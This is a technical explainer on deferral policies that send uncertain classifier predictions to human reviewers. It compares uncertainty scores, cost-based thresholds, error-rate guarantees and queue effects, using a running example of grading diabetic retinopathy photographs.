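# Deferral policies for classifiers: choosing an uncertainty score that sends cases to humans, and measuring whether it works

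## What a deferral policy is

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might assign a disease grade to a scan, or label a post "allowed" or "prohibited". Some of its answers will be wrong, and the organisation running it usually has people who could answer instead, but not enough for every case. A deferral policy is the rule that decides, for each case, whether the classifier's prediction stands or a human decides. Online platforms moderate content this way. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a model usually catches the obviously prohibited material, while ambiguous posts go to moderators, who can apply cultural context and common sense.

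Most policies use an uncertainty score, a number computed for each case from the classifier's output. The policy ranks cases by this score and sends the highest-scoring ones to people. If the score is poor, reviewers spend their time on cases the classifier got right, while its errors go unreviewed. Much of the research is therefore about which score to use, and especially whether a single number is enough when some mistakes do far more harm than others.

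### A running case: grading retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Missing a severe case can cost the patient their sight, while a false alarm leads only to a follow-up examination. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, pooled three public collections of retinal photographs, 39,970 in all, to study deferral under these lopsided stakes. The clinical scale has five grades. They merged the two most severe, since both call for urgent referral, which left four:

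| Grade | Condition | Share of images | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No retinopathy | 70.4% | Safe |
| 1 | Mild | 7.4% | Safe |
| 2 | Moderate | 16.3% | Critical |
| 3 | Severe | 5.8% | Critical |

The critical grades require treatment. Mistaking a critical grade for a safe one is the costly error.

Their classifier correctly graded 79.4% of 7,948 test images from patients who were not in the training data, leaving about 1,640 errors. Some of these errors would have much worse consequences than others. The classifier put 220 Grade 3 images in Grade 2, and those patients would still receive treatment. But it also put 548 Grade 2 images and 107 Grade 3 images in Grade 0, so it graded 655 of the 1,777 critical images, more than a third, as healthy.

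Suppose a clinic uses this classifier and its specialists have time to review a fifth of the photographs. The classifier then decides the other 80% alone. That share is the coverage, and the deferral rate is one minus the coverage. On the test set, the specialists could review about 1,590 images. Even a ranking that put every error first would leave about 50 errors unreviewed. The number of critical images is clearly higher than 1,590, so the specialists could not check every patient who needs treatment even if the clinic had a list of them.

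### From probabilities to a decision

The classifier gives each photograph four probabilities, one per grade, that sum to one. In an invented example, the probabilities are 0.55 for Grade 0, 0.10 for Grade 1, 0.30 for Grade 2 and 0.05 for Grade 3. The classifier predicts the grade with the highest probability, here Grade 0. The simplest uncertainty score in common use, MaxProb, is one minus that probability, which is 0.45 in this example.

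To set the threshold, the clinic computes the score for a batch of earlier photographs and finds the value that a fifth of them exceed. If that value is 0.38, the new image's score is above it, so a specialist grades the photograph and that grade is final. Another image, with a probability of 0.92 for Grade 0, has a score of 0.08, so the classifier's prediction stands and no person looks at the image.

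If that second patient actually has moderate retinopathy, the result is a silent failure, a wrong prediction that the policy did not defer. The phrase goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, where Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned that classifiers often "fail silently" by assigning high probabilities to wrong answers. One of their examples was a diagnostic model that fails to flag difficult cases for a doctor.

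At a fixed coverage, only the order of the scores affects which cases are deferred. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that the score ranks all the cases and the threshold sets the cutoff. Squaring every score would change the threshold but not the decisions. A score can therefore be a poor estimate of the chance of error and still work well for deferral, provided it ranks the cases most likely to be errors first.

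However, the MaxProb score reflects only how likely an error is, and some errors do more harm than others. Toure and Stephens give the example of two images, one with probabilities of 0.6 for Grade 0 and 0.4 for Grade 1, the other with 0.6 for Grade 0 and 0.4 for Grade 2. Both have a MaxProb score of 0.4. For the first patient, the choice is between no disease and mild disease, neither of which calls for treatment. The second patient may need treatment and not get it. A clinic that could review only one more image would want to review the second, but MaxProb ranks the two equally.

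### Who answers when the classifier does not

A score and a threshold can serve three quite different arrangements, and the literature often runs them together.

A classifier may abstain and leave a case unanswered, which is usually counted as a fixed penalty per case. In some systems, an automatic default takes over. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) treats abstention in recommendation and triage systems largely as returning to a standard ranking or withholding an intervention.

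When a model defers to a human, the human's errors count too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, illustrate this with a melanoma detector that is inaccurate on melanomas that lack pigment. A policy that considers only the model would pass all of these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, it is better to keep the model's prediction. In the retinal case, an image with a MaxProb score of 0.45 has roughly a 45% chance of a wrong grade, if the probabilities can be taken at face value. At that same score, deferral is well worth it if the specialist errs on 10% of such images, but harmful if the specialist errs on 50%. Nalisnick and colleagues state the ideal rule for when all errors are equally bad, which is to defer when the human's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely class, given what the model can observe.

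Recent applied work takes the same view. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), on glaucoma screening, argues that a clinical system has to consider whether the human is likely to improve the outcome, as well as whether the model is uncertain. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, evaluates human review as part of the operating policy, so the reliability and cost of review affect the result.

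The third arrangement passes the case to a larger model. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) studies when a weak language model should escalate to a stronger one, and a cascade does this with a series of models, ordered by how much computation they use. The aim is mostly to save computation. Researchers can often assume that the larger model is at least as good on every case, but they shouldn't assume this of a human expert, such as a specialist at the end of a long clinic.

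Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, compare abstaining, escalating and keeping the classifier's prediction in one calculation. They assume an "oracle", a stronger model or an expert, that gives the true probabilities for each case. Even the oracle incurs some loss, because some cases are ambiguous. Keeping the classifier's prediction incurs its expected loss, consulting the oracle incurs the oracle's loss plus a penalty for the consultation, and abstaining incurs a fixed penalty. The best action is the one with the smallest total.

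Suppose the classifier's expected loss is 0.45, the fee for consulting the oracle is 0.10, and the penalty for abstaining is 0.30. If the oracle's loss would be 0.40, consulting it gives a total loss of 0.50, which is worse than keeping the prediction, and abstaining is best. If the oracle's loss would be 0.05, the total is 0.15 and consulting it is best. The classifier's expected loss is the same in both cases, but the oracle can remove much more of it in the second. A policy based only on the classifier's expected loss will therefore sometimes consult an oracle that reduces the loss by less than the fee.

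### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and that more training data would not remove. For example, experts may disagree about whether a blurred photograph shows a healthy retina or moderate disease. A network trained on a million more photographs should still divide its probability between those grades.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. For example, the training data may contain no photographs from a certain type of camera. A specialist might quickly grade a sharp photograph from that camera, but the network's output is unreliable because nothing in training determined how it should respond to such images. Adding photographs from that camera to the training data would remove the problem.

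One set of probabilities cannot separate the two. Methods that try to do so collect posterior samples, several probability predictions for the same case. ("Posterior" is the Bayesian term for the range of model parameters that remain plausible after training.) There are three common ways to get them:

- An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Each contributes one prediction. Toure and Stephens used five in one of their experiments.
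- Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Engineers normally turn it off afterwards. With dropout left on at prediction time, repeated passes of one image through one network give different answers.
- A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for its weights instead of fixed values, and each pass draws a new set. The main retinal classifier is of this type, with 30 passes per image.

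The predictive mean μ is the average of the samples, and μ_k is its value for class k. The prediction and the MaxProb score are both computed from μ.

For the blurred photograph, every sample might give about 0.5 to Grade 0 and 0.5 to Grade 2. For the photograph from the unfamiliar camera, half the samples might give 0.95 to Grade 0 and the other half 0.95 to Grade 2. The predictive mean for both photographs is 0.5 for each grade, so both have a MaxProb score of 0.5. The predictions differ only in how much the samples disagree, which is what epistemic scores measure.

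The clinic is often right to defer the unfamiliar camera's image and not the blurred one, but this depends on what information the specialist has. Uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the information in the input. A doctor who can read the patient's history or take a second photograph may settle a case that no amount of training on single photographs would settle. Nalisnick and colleagues give this access to extra information as the reason a human can outperform even the best possible predictor built on the model's inputs.

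The samples are also only an approximation. Five networks can agree on a wrong grade, and Toure and Stephens note that dropout is known to produce regions of spurious confidence. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are sometimes correlated, since hard cases tend to be both ambiguous and poorly learned. Peale and colleagues found that routing cases by their reducible uncertainty helped when it was not too strongly correlated with the irreducible part. In some other settings, their method did not significantly improve on simpler baselines.

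### Origins

The idea predates the practical use of neural networks. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read printed characters, where worn type and noise in the device corrupted the input. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory and let the machine reject a character. One of its two criteria was to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate, which is very nearly the retinal clinic's problem. Chow's 1970 rule for when to reject is the standard way to derive a threshold from costs.

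El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option. They described such a system as a classifier paired with a selection function, and measured it by its coverage and its average loss on the cases it accepts. For data without label noise and a finite set of candidate classifiers, one of them perfect, they showed that a system can avoid all errors by answering only when every candidate consistent with the training data gives the same label. The share of rejected cases then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. This rate isn't guaranteed with infinitely many candidates, because even for linear classifiers, some data distributions force any error-free system to reject everything. The rule is an early relative of the ensemble methods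 because it rejects cases based on disagreement between classifiers, without using a probability threshold.

Hendrycks and Gimpel then made the maximum probability the standard baseline for neural networks. It has lasted because it ranked predictions well in their tests, which used small networks by present standards. On handwritten digits, a correct prediction had a higher maximum probability than a wrong one in 97% of random pairs, and on a harder set with 100 kinds of object the figure was 87%. People distrust it because its values were poor guides to the chance of error. Wrong digit predictions still had an average maximum probability of 86%, and random noise received 91%.

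In all this work, a rejected case left the system. Madras and colleagues accounted for the person who decides the case next by replacing the fixed penalty for rejection with that person's loss on it. They called the resulting training problem "learning to defer" and proved that the older rejection problem is a special case in which the human's loss is the same on every example. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them with bringing the human's decisions into the cost function, and credits earlier work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with training the predictor and the rejection rule together. Because they lacked records of real decisions, Madras and colleagues tested their method on partly synthetic data, with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent.

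## Setting the costs, the threshold and the review budget

A clinic can set its threshold to fill its specialists' time, as in the running example. This fixes the workload, but to judge whether reviewing a fifth of the photographs is too much or too little, the clinic has to assign a cost to a wrong grade and to a review.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that every error costs 1, every review costs d in the same units, and the reviewer is always right. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the MaxProb score is the chance that its prediction is wrong, so it is also the expected cost of keeping that prediction. The clinic should therefore defer when the score exceeds d, which is Chow's 1970 rule. At d = 0.2, a specialist reviews every photograph with more than a 20% chance of a wrong grade.

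The threshold depends only on the ratio of the review cost to the error cost, so a clinic that puts an error at €500 and a review at €100 gets the same threshold of 0.2. With four grades, the highest probability is at least 0.25, so the MaxProb score cannot exceed 0.75. If a review costs more than three quarters as much as an error, no case can reach the threshold, and the clinic should keep every prediction.

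Unlike a policy with a fixed coverage, Chow's rule depends on the values of the scores as well as their order, so it goes wrong when the classifier's probabilities are too high. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On 1,000 held-out images, the average MaxProb score (one minus the top probability) was 0.019, but the error rate was 0.076. With a review cost of 0.05, Chow's rule would probably let the classifier decide many images on which its chance of error is well above 5%. Before a clinic sets a threshold from its costs, it should check on labelled photographs that the classifier is wrong on about 20% of cases with a score of 0.2.

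### When the reviewer can be wrong

If the specialist sometimes makes mistakes, the expected cost of deferring is the review fee plus the probability that the specialist gets that photograph wrong. With a fee of 0.02, the threshold is 0.07 if the specialist errs on 5% of such photographs and 0.32 if the specialist errs on 30%.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves the equivalent rule for two classifiers, which is to hand a case over when the expected fall in error exceeds the cost of doing so. It also shows that the penalty for a wrong choice is proportional to the gap between the two error probabilities. Wrong choices near the threshold therefore do little harm, and a clinic needs a good estimate of human error mainly where the specialist is much better or much worse than the classifier.

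The rule extends to several reviewers. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the best policy chooses the expert with the lowest total of fee and expected loss. Suppose a junior grader costs 0.01 per photograph and a specialist 0.02. On hard photographs, where the junior errs 12% of the time and the specialist 5%, the totals are 0.13 and 0.07, so the specialist should decide. On easy ones, where both err 2% of the time, the totals are 0.03 and 0.04, so the junior should decide.

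When the human reviewer can also make mistakes, the most uncertain case is not always the best one to defer. Suppose each review counts as a loss of 0.02. A sharp photograph from an unfamiliar camera has a MaxProb score of 0.25, and the specialist errs on 5% of such images, so deferring it saves 0.25 − (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.18. A blurred photograph has a higher score, 0.30, but the specialist errs on 30% of blurred images, so deferring it loses 0.02. A policy that ranks by MaxProb would still defer the blurred photograph first. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes expert error in the score by reweighting the class probabilities by the expert's loss. Its version of Chow's rule defers cases that are ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert".

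*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) ranked cases in a yes-or-no problem by a plain uncertainty score, m(1 − m), where m is the algorithm's predicted probability, so cases with predictions near 0.5 went to people first. This did better than full automation or all-human work, but predicting the algorithm's error and the human's error separately did better still.

Those predictions need data on how people answered earlier cases, but even good data isn't always enough. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the deferral rule must be accurate enough to identify the cases where the human does better and those where the classifier does, and that this is impossible when the human uses information the system cannot observe. If only the specialist knows which patients have had diabetes for twenty years, the system has to rely on the specialist's average error over photographs that look alike.

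### When some errors cost more than others

The clinic needs a separate cost for each kind of mistake, based on how much harm it does. Suppose a missed critical case costs 20, a false alarm costs 3, a confusion between two grades in the same group costs 1, and a review by a specialist who is always right costs 0.5.

The expected cost of a prediction is then an average over what the true grade might be. Writing L(k, j) for the cost of predicting grade j when the true grade is k:

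expected cost of predicting j = μ_0 · L(0, j) + μ_1 · L(1, j) + μ_2 · L(2, j) + μ_3 · L(3, j)

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any such table of costs. The classifier predicts the class with the lowest expected cost, unless that cost exceeds the cost of a review, in which case it defers. If every error costs 1, this is Chow's rule.

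Here it is on two photographs that MaxProb cannot tell apart:

| Probabilities for Grades 0 to 3 | MaxProb score | Expected cost of keeping Grade 0 | Cost of a review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.5 | Keep |
| 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.5 | Defer |

The calculation uses only the predictive mean, so it doesn't need a measure of how much the posterior samples disagree, and a single pass through a single network would be enough. A score that uses the samples to identify which classes are in doubt may well beat MaxProb, but some or all of that gain may come from knowing which classes are in doubt, which the predictive mean already provides. The fair baseline for such a score is therefore expected cost rather than MaxProb.

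Unequal costs also change what the classifier should predict. Suppose a photograph must be either Grade 0 or Grade 2, and let p be the probability of Grade 2. Predicting Grade 0 has an expected cost of 20p, and predicting Grade 2 has an expected cost of 3(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 3/23, or about 0.13. Above that, predicting Grade 2 has the lower expected cost, even when Grade 0 is several times more probable.

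A review, at 0.5, has a lower expected cost than either prediction when p lies between 0.025 and about 0.83. No MaxProb threshold can reproduce that range, because any threshold that defers a case at p = 0.03 also defers one at p = 0.9. At p = 0.03 the clinic should defer, although the MaxProb score is only 0.03. At p = 0.9 the score is higher, at 0.1, but the clinic should keep the prediction of Grade 2 because the only risk is a 10% chance of a false alarm.

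The cost of deferral includes human error, as before. Suppose the specialist misses 10% of moderate cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy eyes. For the second photograph in the table, deferral costs 0.5 for the review, 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.2 for possible misses and 0.9 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.135 for possible false alarms. The total is 0.835, still well below 2.

At these costs, reviewing every photograph would be cheaper than letting the classifier decide them all, assuming the specialists never err. On the test set of Toure and Stephens, the classifier graded 655 critical images as Grade 0, which at 20 each comes to 13,100, while reviewing all 7,948 images would cost 3,974. The clinic only has time to review a fifth of the images, so it should use the costs to rank them and set the threshold to fit its budget.

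### Three ways to fix the threshold

Many organisations cannot price errors and reviews in the same units. Franc and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid explicit costs, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with the example of pricing the moment when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. An organisation can instead fix the share of cases it will review and accept whatever error rate results, or fix the highest error rate it will tolerate among the unreviewed cases and accept whatever workload results.

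Franc and colleagues proved that, under all three approaches, the best policy ranks cases by the expected cost of the prediction and defers those above a cutoff. If several cases tie at the cutoff, the policy may have to accept the predictions for a random share of them to hit the target exactly. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, which they never are in practice. Still, the result means an organisation can work on its score before deciding how to choose the cutoff.

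A review budget therefore implies a cost per review. In the running example, a fifth of the photographs had a MaxProb score above 0.38. If all errors cost 1 and specialists are always right, that cutoff is optimal only when a review costs 0.38. If the clinic believes a review costs 0.1, it is leaving photographs with scores between 0.1 and 0.38 to the classifier when sending them to a specialist would cost less, and hiring another specialist would save more than it costs.

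A maximum error rate applies to the average of the accepted cases rather than to each case. If most accepted photographs have a 1% chance of error, a policy with a 5% limit can also accept some with a 15% chance. The cutoff on a single case's chance of error is therefore usually higher than the limit.

### Guaranteeing a maximum error rate

The simplest way to meet a 5% limit is to choose the threshold at which 5% of accepted predictions in a labelled sample are wrong. However, the sample's error rate may be lower than the true rate by chance. If the true rate at that threshold is 6%, the clinic will exceed its limit from the first day.

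Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), allows for this. The user sets a maximum for the selective risk, the error rate among the cases that were not deferred, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The procedure uses a calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases that played no part in training, and runs as follows:

1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
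2. Count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would turn up only with a small probability, worked out exactly from the binomial distribution.
4. If the bound is below the maximum, move the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, accept fewer.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

With m calibration cases, the search takes about log₂ m steps, or 13 for 5,000 cases. Each bound uses δ divided by the number of steps, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

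Geifman and El-Yaniv used a CIFAR-10 network that was right on 93.5% of images. With about 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.001, they guaranteed an error rate below 1% on the images the network decided, which were 78% of the total. On separate test images, that error rate was 0.92%. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the network could decide only 21% of the images with a guarantee of 2%.

The guarantee holds however bad the score is, but a poor score lowers coverage because the procedure has to reject more correct predictions along with the wrong ones. A weak classifier also lowers coverage.

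Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, applied SGR to a much harder problem, identifying molecules from mass spectra, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into. Their model ranks candidate molecules from a database. It ranked the right molecule first for 13% of spectra and in the top 20 for 48%. They calibrated on half of the 17,556 test spectra and measured on the other half. When they counted a top-20 list without the right molecule as an error and allowed a 50% error rate, the model could keep up to 87% of spectra. When only the first-ranked candidate counted, the same procedure could keep only a small subset, too few to be of much use to a chemist. The observed error rate stayed below the target at every setting they tried.

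The guarantee mainly requires that the calibration cases and future cases be independent draws from the same source. Two photographs of the same patient are not independent, so a clinic that counts them as two cases will overstate its evidence.

It also covers only the overall error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of false positives and false negatives to later work. A clinic could meet a 5% limit on errors even if every error were a missed critical case.

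### How many labelled cases a guarantee takes

The binomial bound is easy to work out when the accepted cases contain no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 299. So we need about 300 accepted cases without an error to support "below 1%" at 95% confidence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the general shortcut that, with no errors in n independent trials, the error rate is below roughly 3/n.

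One error raises the requirement to about 470 cases, and two raise it to about 630. Deferred cases do not count towards these totals, so at 80% coverage, 300 accepted cases require 375 labelled photographs.

Testing performance on critical cases takes more labelled images. To show that the classifier labels fewer than 1% of accepted critical images as safe, the clinic needs about 300 accepted critical images with no misses. Critical grades make up 22% of the retinal collection, so the clinic must label at least 1,360 photographs, and more if the policy defers some of the critical ones. The retinal classifier would fail this test at most thresholds. Even a perfect ranking would barely bring its overall error rate below 1% at 80% coverage.

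These numbers apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. Suppose the clinic instead tries 20 thresholds, computes a separate 95% bound for each, and picks the passing threshold with the highest coverage. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, and this way of choosing favours thresholds that passed by luck. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure probability by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound has to hold at 99.75% confidence, and the number of error-free cases needed for a 1% limit rises from 300 to about 600.

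Gogulapati's experiment compared five scores at 21 thresholds each and three sizes of calibration set, which makes 315 rules, and allowed each bound a failure probability of 0.05/315. With a 5% limit on the error rate among accepted images, the MaxProb policy could accept 70.8% of test images after calibration on 250 images, 80.4% after 500 and 84.8% after 1,000. The network's error rate without any deferral was 7.1%. At the largest calibration size, the observed error rate among accepted images was 2.1%, so the policy deferred many images it could have accepted within the limit. The result comes from one training run on one collection.

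The statistical penalty for searching over thresholds can be reduced. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for two procedures. The first applies the Bonferroni correction to a grid of thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. The second chooses one threshold on development data and certifies it on fresh data, without a correction. The second is often simpler for a clinic with a few thousand labelled photographs. Both are also better justified than SGR's search, in which each new threshold depends on labels the procedure has already used.

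*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead picks the smallest confidence threshold that meets the target on the calibration data, and derives its bound from how stable that choice is when the data change slightly.

Some researchers openly skip the correction. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds, claims no overall guarantee, and uses held-out test data to show how the chosen threshold behaves. That is reasonable for research, but an organisation that has promised a regulator an error rate below 1% needs the correction or the fresh data.

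### Global, adaptive and confidence-aware deferral

So far, all cases have had the same cutoff. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, compared a single cutoff with two alternatives on a related task, marking the blood vessels in a retinal photograph. Each pixel is a case, which the classifier labels as vessel or background.

The global policy defers every pixel whose uncertainty exceeds one fixed value. The adaptive policy sets a separate cutoff for each image so that it defers the same share of pixels in each. The confidence-aware policy multiplies the uncertainty by 1 − c, where c measures how far the predicted probability p is from 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Maganti's example, two pixels both have an uncertainty of 0.05. The one with p = 0.52 gets a score of 0.048 and the one with p = 0.92 gets 0.008, so the policy defers the first one sooner.

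Maganti tested each policy on 20 images with two measures of uncertainty. The first came from 30 passes with dropout left on, and the second came from test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of the image and measures how much the outputs vary.

| Uncertainty from | Policy | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate among kept pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Global | 33.4% | 26.5% |
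| Dropout | Adaptive | 25.0% | 42.4% |
| Dropout | Confidence-aware | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Augmentation | Global | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Augmentation | Adaptive | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Augmentation | Confidence-aware | 12.1% | 55.1% |

The comparison is clearest in the dropout rows, where the confidence-aware policy removed more error than the global one while deferring a third as many pixels. The augmentation rows are harder to interpret because the adaptive policy removed the most error but also deferred about twice as many pixels as the other two, and deferring more pixels usually removes more error whatever the policy.

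Maganti also compared the policies at equal deferral rates. With augmentation and 20% of pixels deferred, the global policy reduced error by 44.8%, the adaptive one by 61.3% and the confidence-aware one by 60.7%. This comparison is fairer, and it still favours the two alternatives. However, the global policy's 44.8% doesn't fit the main results, where it removed 55.1% of the error with only 13.2% of pixels deferred. Maganti also says that a global rule with "the same uncertainty" removes only a third as much error. That is true of the global policy with dropout, but with augmentation the global policy achieved more than two thirds of the adaptive policy's reduction.

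The advantage of a separate cutoff for each image is surprising at first, because Franc and colleagues' result would make one global cutoff the best choice if the scores were true expected costs. Separate cutoffs can do better only if the same score corresponds to different expected costs in different images, for example because a dark photograph raises the uncertainty of every pixel, whether or not it is classified correctly. A clinic with several cameras could check for this by comparing the error rate at a given score across cameras.

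With two classes, 1 − c is twice the MaxProb score, so the confidence-aware score multiplies an uncertainty measure by MaxProb. The main comparison omits MaxProb alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from combining the two. The figures count only the classifier's errors on the pixels it kept, and no people reviewed the rest.

### What breaks a threshold

A threshold that worked on calibration data can fail in use even though nobody has changed it.

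One cause is scores packed into a tiny range. In Gogulapati's experiment, most images had a top probability very close to 1, so their MaxProb scores differed only in small decimals. Those differences still helped separate correct predictions from errors. The 5,000 most confident of the 10,000 test images contained 8 errors, and the next 2,000 contained 35. Storing scores to two decimal places loses this order and creates thousands of ties. A small numerical change, such as one caused by a software update, can also push a large share of cases across a cutoff of 0.002. It helps to store scores at full precision, define the cutoff as a percentile of recent scores, and check the deferral rate after every update.

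Another cause is a change in the mix of cases. Suppose 90% of the accepted photographs come from one camera, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% from another, with an error rate of 5%. The overall rate is 0.95%, which meets a 1% limit. If the second camera's share rises to half, the overall rate becomes 2.75%, even though the classifier, the threshold and each camera's error rate are unchanged. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that an overall guarantee does not cover any particular subgroup. At worst, a policy meets the limit for the majority and breaks it for a minority, and the procedure cannot detect this. Calibrating separately for each camera would help, but would require a few hundred labelled cases from each.

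The images can also change. Maganti found that the uncertainty scores ranked errors almost as well on two collections from other sources as on the original one. Mild noise and blur had a much larger effect, cutting the adaptive policy's error reduction from 45.6% to 7.9%. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a threshold that still works at another hospital will also work when the lens is dirty.

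The third cause is a queue. A budget of one fifth is an average, but photographs arrive unevenly. If the deferral rate exactly matches the specialists' average capacity, a backlog builds up on busy days. Quiet days don't fully clear it, because specialists can't review photographs that haven't arrived yet.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the cost of deferral. They study a language model that answers questions one at a time and can pass a question to experts. Each deferral incurs a review fee, and every round a question waits adds a holding cost. They prove that the best policy defers when the expected cost of an error exceeds the review fee plus the extra future cost of lengthening the queue, so the threshold rises with the backlog.

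Their experiments set the cost of an error at 1, the review fee at 0.25 and the holding cost at 0.03 per round, with a 35% chance each round that the experts finish a question. For the last question of a run, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Questions already waiting | Defer if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.91 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.25, the system would keep sending questions with a 30% chance of error to experts who already had seven questions waiting. In the experiments, policies that accounted for the queue generally did much better than policies that ignored it whenever questions could pile up. The advantage disappeared when experts cleared every question before the next one arrived.

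Saketos and colleagues also address a problem that affects any threshold in use. The system receives the right answer only for the questions it defers. If it overestimates the model's accuracy at a certain confidence level, it stops deferring questions at that level and never receives the expert answers that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm guards against this by using the lowest accuracy consistent with the data so far, so it defers more at first and less as expert answers come in.

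On a set of medical exam questions, the confidence measure was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed, and it was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the paper's best learning algorithm, where the excess is measured against a policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. The paper's analysis assumes that experts are always right, however long the queue, so it leaves out any mistakes that reviewers make because they are rushed.

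## Uncertainty scores that give one number per case

Researchers most often compare four uncertainty scores. MaxProb and entropy need only the predictive mean μ, so a single network is enough to compute them. Mutual information (MI) and summed variance need the separate posterior samples, so they require several networks or several passes for every photograph.

### Four formulas

| Score | Formula | What it leaves out |
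|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 1 − max_k μ_k | How the remaining probability divides among the other classes, and whether the samples agree |
| Entropy of the mean | H(μ) = −Σ_k μ_k ln μ_k | Whether the samples agree |
| MI | H(μ) − (1/S) Σ_s H(p⁽ˢ⁾) | Any doubt that all the samples share |
| Summed variance | Σ_k σ_k² | Any doubt that all the samples share, and much of their disagreement about rare classes |

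Here S is the number of samples, p⁽ˢ⁾ is the set of probabilities in sample s, and σ_k² is the variance of class k's probability across the samples.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. With four grades, the maximum is ln 4, about 1.39. Mutual information (MI) is the entropy of the mean of the sampled predictions minus their average entropy. If all the sampled predictions are identical, the two terms are equal and MI is 0, however uncertain each prediction is.

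The blurred photograph and the photograph from an unfamiliar camera show the difference. Each has a predictive mean of 0.5 for both Grade 0 and Grade 2.

| Score | Blurred: every sample gives (0.5, 0.5) | Unfamiliar camera: half the samples give (0.95, 0.05), half (0.05, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MI | 0 | 0.49 |
| Summed variance | 0 | 0.405 |

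A policy that ranks cases by mutual information (MI) ranks the blurred photograph the same as one for which every sample gives Grade 0 a probability of 0.99. It sends neither case to a human, although its prediction for the blurred photograph is wrong half the time.

MaxProb and entropy disagree when the number of classes in contention varies. For example, a photograph with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.69, and one with (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) has an entropy of 1.18, so a policy that ranks by entropy defers the second one first. But the first prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 45% for the second. If all errors are equally serious, the clinic should defer the first photograph before the second, whether the alternative to Grade 0 is one grade or three.

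With two classes this cannot happen, because both scores depend only on how far the higher probability is above 0.5. They therefore rank cases identically, and a two-class task cannot show which is better. MI can still rank two-class cases differently, as the table shows. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a policy that uses MI across five networks as its main deferral score when classifying nodules as benign or malignant. The study aimed to test whether disagreement among the networks could identify images that need review, so MI was a natural choice. However, such a policy will not defer an image if all five networks output a 50% chance of malignancy.

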